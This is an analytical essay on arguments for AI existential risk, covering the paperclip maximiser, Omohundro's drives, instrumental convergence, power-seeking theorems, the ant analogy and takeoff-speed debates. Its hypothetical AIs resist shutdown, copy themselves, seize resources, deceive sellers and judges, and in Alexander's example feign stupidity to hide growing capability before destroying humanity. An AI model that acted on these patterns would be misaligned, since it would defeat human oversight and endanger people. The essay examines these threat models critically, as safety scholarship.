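In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used the example of a paperclip machine to show that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its only goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described how a superintelligence could get this goal by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal, and it turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

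Bostrom doesn't mention any deaths, but nobody could live on a planet turned into factories. The goal has no upper limit and gives people no value, so the AI always has a reason to make more paperclips, and no loss of life counts against doing so. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a similar story with a respectable goal, in which a program meant to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

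Both stories assume that the AI is enormously powerful. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and that it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. He also thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days. Without that power, the paperclip machine would just be a factory with a bad control program, and people would turn it off.

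Bostrom was more hopeful in the 2003 paper than its most famous example suggests. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, since making itself unfriendly would defeat that goal. He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology used by armies or terrorists.

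### Omohundro's drives

Bostrom mentioned only briefly that the paperclip machine would defend its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) tried to derive this and other behaviour from what goal-seeking systems have in common. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources.

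He assumed only that the robot picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would improve every later game. If its builders blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a future version that cared about something else would play less chess, and to avoid being switched off, since it could then play none. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any purpose, and nothing in the goal of playing chess counts against hurting people to get them.

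Omohundro thought the argument about the off switch was too simple to dispute. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it and explain it to friends, but members of his audiences stood up red in the face to object.

Omohundro argued that an AI would tend towards one clear goal because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep buying tickets forever without ending up anywhere better. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A self-improving AI would also look for inconsistencies that nobody had exploited yet. If it removed them all, it would behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

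In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) was less sure about this pressure. He pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, and it saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. The same should hold for preferences, because a traveller with circular preferences loses nothing if he never has the chance to go round the circle. Omohundro allowed that an AI would remove its irrationalities only if doing so did not take too many resources. There is some pressure towards a single consistent goal, but neither Bostrom nor Omohundro measured its strength. A system with many half-formed goals, each tied to a particular kind of task, would have much less reason to gather resources for any one of them.

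Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects the chess example. A chess program searches through sequences of legal moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would make it better at chess but would never lead it to consider electric plugs. This is right about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's argument therefore needs a system that can act in the world and predict how its actions will affect its own future. An AI agent that can send email, run code and rent computers comes much closer to this than a chess program does.

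Omohundro also discussed how a goal-seeking system might become useless instead of dangerous. If the robot's goal is to maximise the number in its register of wins, it can raise the number directly and stop playing. Designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of real games. But a useless robot isn't necessarily safe, because it would still have a reason to stop people from resetting the register.

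### People as atoms

Yudkowsky put the point about resources in its best-known form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence follows a passage in which an AI acquires molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Very few of the possible arrangements contain living people, so an AI that chooses one without considering people will almost certainly choose one that has none.

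People usually expect a killer to have a reason, but in Yudkowsky's story the AI kills by default and would need a reason not to. He later described this as an opportunity cost, since a paperclip-maximising AI that leaves a person alive gives up the paperclips it could have made from that person. This argument was part of a list of premises that the economist Bryan Caplan answers one by one (Caplan 2016). The first premise was the orthogonality thesis. Caplan accepted the part of it that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

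Taken literally, the atoms in people's bodies would be a weak reason for an AI to kill them, because eight billion people have a combined mass of about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. The land, sunlight and breathable air that people depend on would be far more useful to a large industrial project than their bodies. The argument therefore depends on how much of the planet the AI would use and how much it would lose by leaving enough for people to live on. Writers began to estimate that loss properly only after 2022.

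The story also gives the AI nearly unlimited power. Yudkowsky defended this as a conservative engineering assumption, arguing that if an AI would hurt people once it had magical powers, its design is wrong, whether or not it ever gets them. This is a sensible rule for a designer, but a forecast of extinction also needs evidence that an AI will acquire such powers, which the rule doesn't provide.

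### Any goal, similar means

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom separated two claims that the earlier stories had combined. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. Someone can use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and having more of it doesn't by itself make one goal more attractive than the other.

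Bostrom gave several reasons why a highly intelligent AI might still count sand or kill people, despite the objection that it would realise the first is pointless and the second is wrong. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, learning a moral truth would not change what an AI does. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Moral beliefs might motivate an AI but be overridden by a stronger standing desire, or an AI might be extremely good at planning without ever forming such beliefs. Even if a fully rational agent must care about morality, an AI could be very effective without being fully rational in that sense.

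Bostrom allowed exceptions: a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also made clear that the thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones developers will actually produce. It means we can't assume that a superintelligence must be wise and kind, but it doesn't show that one will probably be indifferent. For that, Bostrom relied on a separate judgement that a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, is probably easier to build into a machine than human values. That judgement needs new support for systems trained on human writing and then rewarded for helpful answers, because their developers are not choosing at random from all possible goals.

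The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the means that agents with different goals would share. Bostrom discussed five, and qualified each of them.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When an agent may not bother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying in existence | It can do more for its goal later | Copies or successors with the same goal can carry on |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for those | Others will make a deal only if it adopts a new goal that they can check |
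| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or thinking costs more than it gains |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | Most physical projects need matter and energy | It can't use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Some of the exceptions are ordinary. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

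The entry on resources matters most for extinction, because most of the others can be satisfied without affecting people. Bostrom argued that even an AI with a limited goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

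The argument depends heavily on the AI facing no penalty for using more resources. If a designer attached even a small penalty to using energy, the AI would reach a point where another check was no longer worthwhile. Bostrom applied the argument chiefly to a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could send self-copying probes into space and collect almost unlimited material for the effort of building the first probe. He said that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, and that competition complicates matters in ways nobody fully understood.

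Bostrom also argued that years of helpfulness would be weak evidence about what an AI would do after becoming much more powerful. An AI whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation brought it more decimals. If its circumstances changed so that it expected more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

He gave two reasons why such an AI might destroy people. It could use them as physical resources, and they might threaten it. Only the first would make their destruction a side effect. An AI that kills people to stop them from switching it off intends their deaths, even if only as a means to another goal. This second motive would be strongest while people could still interfere, and would fade as the AI became more powerful than they were, unless they might build a rival.

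### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Many AI researchers and psychologists thought these arguments wrongly assumed that machines would have human ambitions. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that such stories project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained the objection more fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans tend to associate intelligence with the wish to dominate because they descend from social primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank. Natural selection produced that wish, and an AI that never went through natural selection would have no reason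 to share it.

This is a good argument against the malevolent robots of films, but not against Bostrom. Pinker's sentence is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, and if intelligence brings no particular goals with it, it doesn't bring kindness either. An AI can also seek resources without any taste for power. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of an assistant asked to find a great television at a great price. The assistant can browse the web, write emails and run code. Even without feelings, it could deceive a seller or break into a shop's website as a step towards a cheap television, just as sacrificing a knight can be a step towards checkmate.

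LeCun's other argument, that designers would build in safeguards and correct their mistakes as they went along, is harder to answer. He made it in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it can disable that person first, doing so is part of its best plan. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to give it such an objective without safeguards.

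So the two sides mostly agreed about what a badly designed machine would do, but disagreed about whether people would build one and fail to correct it in time. A slow rise in capability would support LeCun's view, because early failures would be small. Against that, developers today reward behaviour that people or automatic tests judge to be good, rather than writing down an objective and checking it for gaps. *Cold Takes* describes how this can go wrong without anyone being foolish. Suppose a judge holds a mistaken belief and marks a true answer as bad. A model that has learned to be honest loses marks on that question, while one that has learned to tell judges what they will believe does not. The two score the same when the judge is right, so training slightly favours the second model. The article assumes that developers take no special measures against this, so it describes a danger they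 have to deal with rather than predicting what will happen.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words, and other researchers later put the argument into mathematics. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. For example, suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and being switched off has the highest value in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that chooses by the value of the final outcome does better by staying on. If it could reach 999 outcomes by staying on, it would do better that way in 999 of every 1,000 cases.

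Turner and colleagues defined the power of a position as how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, which give each state of the world a score. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Roughly, the symmetry is that one choice leads to a copy of every option the other offers, plus additional ones. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their illustrations, staying alive leaves many outcomes possible, while being caught by a ghost leads to only one.

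The theorem confirms that Omohundro and Bostrom were not simply reading human ambition into machines, because the tendency to keep options open comes from the structure of the situation and appears even when the goals are random. But "most reward functions" is a count of possible functions, and developers don't choose among them at random. In the small case, a developer who wants the off switch to work would try to choose one of the six orders in which the robot gains by letting someone use it. The theorem has no bearing on whether training reliably achieves that, which is an empirical question.

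The result also applies only to agents that act perfectly, which trained systems don't. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to many kinds of imperfect decision-making, though still by counting across possible goals. Finally, power here means having options, so a robot that steps away from its off switch has gained power without harming anyone. People lose out only if the AI's options conflict with theirs, as they would over farmland or electricity, and the theorem doesn't show how often that happens.

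### How the ant analogy spread

The argument reached the public as an analogy about ants. In 2015 a Reddit user told Stephen Hawking that people thought he believed in evil, Terminator-style machines. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, that is too bad for the ants. The physicist Max Tegmark used almost the same example in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (October 2015). Neither article shows who used it first.

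Others used the ant analogy with different building projects. In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris said that people step over ants on the pavement but wipe them out without a second thought when they want to put up a building. Torres, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017, described construction workers clearing the ground for a suburb. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Elon Musk said that people who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants.

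The versions differ in how much the builders know. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice" that the anthill is there. Tegmark's manager finds the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead anyway. Tegmark's version is the better model because a superintelligence would almost certainly notice eight billion people. It would know that its project was going to kill them, but would not consider that reason enough to change the plan.

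The analogy has four premises:

1. The AI has as much power over people as builders have over ants.
2. It gives little or no weight to whether people survive.
3. Its project needs space or materials on which people depend.
4. Sparing people would cost it something, and it does not pay.

In 2015 most critics attacked the first premise. *Undark* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared worrying about superintelligence to seeing better petrol engines and expecting warp drives. His objection was about when superintelligence would arrive, and Bostrom had never claimed that a breakthrough was near. The objection is also weaker now that single AI models can do many kinds of work. The other premises raise problems that do not depend on timing.

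Torres thinks a goal system "even slightly misaligned" with human values could be enough for extinction, and compares a value system that is 90 percent right to a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't reach someone 90 percent like the person you wanted. But values need not work like phone numbers. An AI that cared about people only a little, and had some odd other priorities, might still go round the anthill if that took little effort. In Germany the law protects mound-building wood ants, and volunteers dig up nests and move them before construction starts. Presumably few Germans care much about ants, but their concern is enough because moving a nest costs so little compared with the building.

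### Local destruction and extinction

Ants themselves are the best test of the analogy, and they are nowhere near extinction. People have destroyed an enormous number of colonies through thousands of years of building, ploughing and flooding land, but Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, roughly 2.5 million for every person.

Ants survived because builders want only particular sites and leave the colonies next door alone, not because people were kind. Ants also do well in lawns and under paving stones. People can't get rid of ants even when they try. From the late 1950s the United States government spent two decades spraying and baiting imported fire ants across the South, and the ants spread anyway. So although a builder can easily destroy one colony, humanity can't wipe out ants as a whole. If AI were to people as people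 are to ants, we would expect many people to die wherever they were in the way, but humanity to survive.

The ant analogy makes it easier to believe that an AI would not stop its project out of sympathy for humans, but it does not show that everyone would die. In the paperclip story, everyone dies because the project uses up the entire planet. Someone arguing for extinction must therefore show that an AI would have such a vast project and the power to carry it out.

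The analogy may understate the danger in one respect. When a bulldozer destroys an ant colony, other colonies don't lose their food supply. Most people depend on shared electricity, fuel, fertiliser and trade, so damage in a few places could spread much further.

Species that have lost their habitat are a closer comparison than ants, because they show what happens when indifferent builders use most of the available land. In its 2019 global assessment, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which reports to governments on the state of nature, found that people have significantly altered three quarters of the Earth's land surface. Changes in land use have damaged nature on land and in fresh water more than any other cause. About a million of an estimated eight million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. More than half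 a million land species no longer have enough habitat to survive in the long run unless some of it is restored.

These figures show that a powerful species can threaten a large share of the others without meaning to. Far fewer species have actually gone extinct. The assessment counts at least 680 vertebrate species that people have driven extinct since 1500, about 1 percent of the number known today, and hunting and introduced predators killed off some of those. Losses fall most heavily on species that live in a small area or need special conditions, while rats and pigeons do very well in cities.

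Like rats, humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, which makes them harder to wipe out. But they are large, they breed slowly, and nearly all of them depend on farms. Before farming, the planet supported perhaps a few million people. An AI that took all the farmland could therefore kill more than 99 percent of humanity and still leave survivors, unless it also changed the air or the climate everywhere. The history of habitat loss supports the idea that indifference could end civilisation. It is weaker evidence that indifference could cause human extinction, and no evidence for the speed of a hard takeoff, since most of the loss took centuries.

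### Humans who work for ants

People design AI, whereas ants did not design the humans who build over them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, calls the analogy "very much broken" on this point. People can also test an AI system, retrain it or decide not to release it. This matters for the second premise. Nothing ever made builders care about ants, but developers have a strong interest in making an AI care about people. They can try to do so, though they may fail for the reasons that *Cold Takes* gives.

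Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, then imagines that ants had somehow succeeded in making humans serve them. He asks what this success would look like by the ants' own ideas of what is good for them, and presents each possible arrangement as a short memoir by one of the humans.

In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do these jobs well but never study anything else, so when a disease destroys the colonies, they don't know how to help. In the next, humans are free to pursue the satisfaction they get from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

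Later arrangements restrict the humans more carefully, but each restriction has a drawback. Humans who may only give the ants information cannot explain infection to them. Humans who may only take actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest, but can't develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it. If the anthill is sacred and everything else is open to change, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories and defences to keep one planet unaltered. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand, and decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

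Conitzer concludes that many current ideas about alignment don't seem up to the task if the gap between AI and people really becomes as large as the gap between people and ants. He does not think these ideas are worthless, or that the problem is hopeless. Many researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, such as one far better than people at engineering but with no deeper understanding of the world. Such an AI could still kill everyone. For the larger gap, he thinks a really good solution might require answers to most of the hard problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover for itself.

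The essay adds a kind of failure missing from the paperclip story. Anyone can see why a planet full of paperclip factories is bad, but the ants can't see what is wrong with an anteater farm, and they couldn't tell a good decision by the council from a bad one. In the terms used earlier, the humans' actions are unverifiable as well as unpredictable and unexplained, even if the humans mean well.

How far this carries over depends on whether people would be like ants. Ants have no language for asking questions, following arguments or passing theories on to the next generation. Conitzer considers the possibility that people, with a lot of effort and some help, could learn to understand anything that matters. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the limit, but sees no reason to be confident in it. He notes that after a century physicists still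 have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. They can still calculate with it and check its predictions very precisely, though, while ants have no comparable way to study a fungicide.

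## 2014 to 2023: the case for a gradual takeoff

In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted both sides to write down their curves of returns. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out a year later, has a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get the next gain from that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, treats the formula as true by definition. The formula therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities will change.

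While people do all the work, the effort doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year. Bostrom expected this to change at the "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose its effort is then proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The table shows three cases, each starting with intelligence rising at 10 percent a year.

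| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | First three doublings | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises in proportion | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 | 10, 20 and 40 years | Linear |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 × *I* | 6.9 years each | Exponential |
| Falls in inverse proportion | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 × *I*² | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

The last row is the equation behind Solomonoff's doublings, with a growth exponent of 2. It holds only if recalcitrance keeps falling forever. If recalcitrance falls and then levels off, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than before. That could still be a hard takeoff, since at 10 percent a day intelligence grows tenfold in 23 days.

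The research group AI Impacts lists the three speeds Bostrom distinguished for the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he couldn't exclude a slow one. A rise over three years, which many authors now call slow, would be moderate on this scale.

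He expected optimisation power to grow, because AI near the human level would attract money and researchers and would then contribute to the research itself. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, because a new human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet, its owners might buy many times more hardware, or one missing insight might suddenly make everything else work.

A comment under *Superintelligence 6* raises a good objection to the first two of these. An AI that can read at great speed would surely have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and if extra hardware was cheap and useful, its owners would already have bought it. Both happened with language models. Developers trained them on much of the public web, and bought enormous numbers of chips to do it, when the models were still far less capable than people.

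More effort doesn't always bring faster progress, either. The guide finds surprisingly little relationship between government funding for renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, and several measures of technical progress. A project's products also have to do much of its work before the feedback matters. Suppose Google makes web searches 10 percent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. A good deal could happen before Google's products did enough of the staff's work to make the feedback strong.

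### Weaker systems come first

Hanson had already argued that growth would be shared across the economy. In 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* predicted a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society adjust together. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument. His version doesn't depend on Hanson's view that minds consist of many small pieces.

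In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI before anyone builds the real one. The worse version would still be immensely useful, and could produce almost as much economic growth and military advantage. People would therefore pay for it and use it, and weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrived.

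To make this testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

Christiano's takeoff is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's scenario. The world economy has never doubled in four years. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would rise sixteenfold in 15 years. Christiano thought it would probably take years, not months or decades, to get from AI that could produce 50 percent growth to AI that could produce 100 percent growth. He warned that people could easily mishandle a change that took only a few years if they hadn't prepared for it. He also expected AI to have large effects earlier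 than Yudkowsky did, because it wouldn't have to become superintelligent first.

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI starts as one ten-thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total growth in the first five years is then about 3, 4, 11, 78 and 425 percent. This fails Christiano's test, because the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished. Yet AI grew tenfold every year, and anyone watching the AI industry could have seen the change coming.

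### The 2021 exchange

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in written comments and online chats about whether takeoff would be gradual. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have weaker forerunners, but he denied that the forerunners must have large effects. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. Regulation might also keep a useful forerunner out of use. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because the cars need government approval and an AI could destroy the world without it.

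The AI might also hide the warning signs. In Alexander's illustration, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do so. Its best plan is to act stupid for a year. Its real ability would rise steadily, but everyone else would see a disappointing year followed by a catastrophe.

Christiano had a new answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. Natural selection had not favoured skill at technology or science in chimpanzees, so a small change could make them much better at both. Alexander compares this with a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies work hard to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while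 the systems are still weak.

Yudkowsky replied that natural selection, whatever it was selecting for, did produce a design that opened up many abilities at once. That is true, but it leaves open whether AI developers will reach such a design suddenly or gradually, through a series of useful products. After following the argument, Alexander thought the comparison with evolution was weak evidence.

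Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in a similar way about self-improvement. Christiano thought that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky again drew a comparison with a nuclear pile, whose behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. He guessed that the mediocre AI might come a month or an hour before the great one.

Alexander doubted that the pile was a good model, because improvements to an AI don't decay as a chain reaction does. Even an early coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex made AI research slightly easier. Suppose a breakthrough takes 1,000 hours of human work, and better AI reduces this to 100 hours, then 10, then 1. If human work is the bottleneck, each step makes research ten times faster, and most of the acceleration has already happened by the time the human contribution reaches zero. This is a good reply to the idea of a sudden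 threshold, but it doesn't establish how long the steps take. If they took a week each, there would still be a hard takeoff, even without a sudden threshold.

Much of the remaining dispute was about what to measure. Language models had improved fairly steadily at predicting text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. But the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that no one could tell from those scores when a model would become useful, or what it would suddenly be able to do. Christiano replied that he was happy to use other measures, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and expected gradual change in those too.

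He was right to want a measure on which both sides could make predictions. But a gradual takeoff helps because people can notice what is happening and respond. Progress therefore has to be gradual in something they are watching at the time, not just in data that researchers analyse afterwards.

Neither man was certain. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his test, at about a third. At the time of Alexander's summary, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's side of the question a 69 percent chance, about four points lower than before the debate.

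### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction to bet on, because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more.

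A gold medal would therefore be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures as on Christiano's. After a gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. This assumes that there is no other evidence and that both had thought carefully about the question, which Christiano said they hadn't. He wrote that a gold might raise his own estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent.

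In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, which said that the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reported a gold that month. Some people had been unsure whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest, in a clarification that appears in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market on the question. According to a later comment on his post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

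Yudkowsky had the better forecast, though he too had thought a gold unlikely unless his real figure was well above 16 percent. The result is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said in advance that few people had worked on automatic theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extend, so a surprise there would not count heavily against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Google DeepMind had also reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, so a slightly worse version did come before the gold, as Christiano's argument requires, but only by a year.

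### Davidson's estimate

Christiano's definition can be tested only when the takeoff is well under way. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the length of a takeoff in advance in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). The research institute Epoch AI programmed his model, ran the simulations and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the inputs.

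The model assumes that an AI's capabilities depend on the effective computing power used to train it, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer spends twice as much on chips that do twice as much work per dollar, and uses algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, effective computing power rises eightfold.

Two of the main inputs are how much effective computing power it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy, and how much less would be enough for 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Others are the growth of spending on AI, and how much chips and algorithms improve when more research goes into them. The simulation then runs as a loop:

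1. Spending, chips and algorithms determine how capable the best AI is.
2. Its capability determines what share of tasks AI can do, including tasks in AI research.
3. AI does that share of the research, so chips and algorithms improve faster.
4. Better AI attracts more spending, and the loop begins again.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as 20 percent automation. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, crossing that gap would take four years. At a little over twentyfold, it would take three. The model therefore gives a short takeoff if the gap is narrow, or if AI greatly speeds up research before full automation.

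*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's essays, gives Davidson's central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson was far from certain about the estimate. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he put the chance of going from 20 to 100 percent in under three months at about 10 percent, in under a year at 25 percent, in under three years at 50 percent and in under ten years at 80 percent. He cautioned that these figures, especially the first, were not robust.

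Davidson's measure avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about regulation, because it measures the share of tasks AI could readily do, whether or not the law or an employer allows it. But no official statistic records that share, so it is hard to say when the three years begin. The forecast also dates from a time when AI did very little AI research, so Davidson had to estimate how strong the loop would be from the past productivity of human researchers. The size of the gap was also his judgement about systems nobody had built.

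### Pinker's objection and Alexander's answer

In Davidson's model, the ability to do everything from translation to scientific research depends on one quantity, effective computing power. Steven Pinker thinks this kind of reasoning misunderstands intelligence. In a 2026 open letter to Alexander, he objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He wrote that every intelligent system handles certain kinds of problem well and other kinds badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal about the world.

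Alexander replied in October 2026 with his own letter, observing that people had made similar objections to earlier models. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. In 2022 Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, while Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 then answered the question correctly. The same models also tend to be best at translation, poetry and political forecasting, often without special training in each. Alexander cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto finding that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI scores on any given test.

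Alexander also cites a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people. It argues that "larger" is meaningless because a snake is long but thin and a bubble has a large surface but little substance, although a cruise ship is still larger than a person. Alexander thinks "more intelligent" is vague in the same harmless way, and that a machine could be indisputably more intelligent than people.

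Alexander convincingly rebuts the claim that general comparisons make no sense. The single factor is less impressive than it sounds, since newer models usually have more computing power and more data on every subject, and would improve at everything together even if their abilities were largely unrelated. But his forecast only requires developers to keep improving all of these abilities, as they have so far, whether or not the abilities share a cause.

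None of this addresses the other half of Pinker's objection, because test scores can't show how far a very intelligent system would get without new experiments. Like the delays in Luuk's simulations, the need for experiments limits work on drugs or factories much more than work on software. The objection also applies to people, who can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, yet gained enormous power over every other animal.

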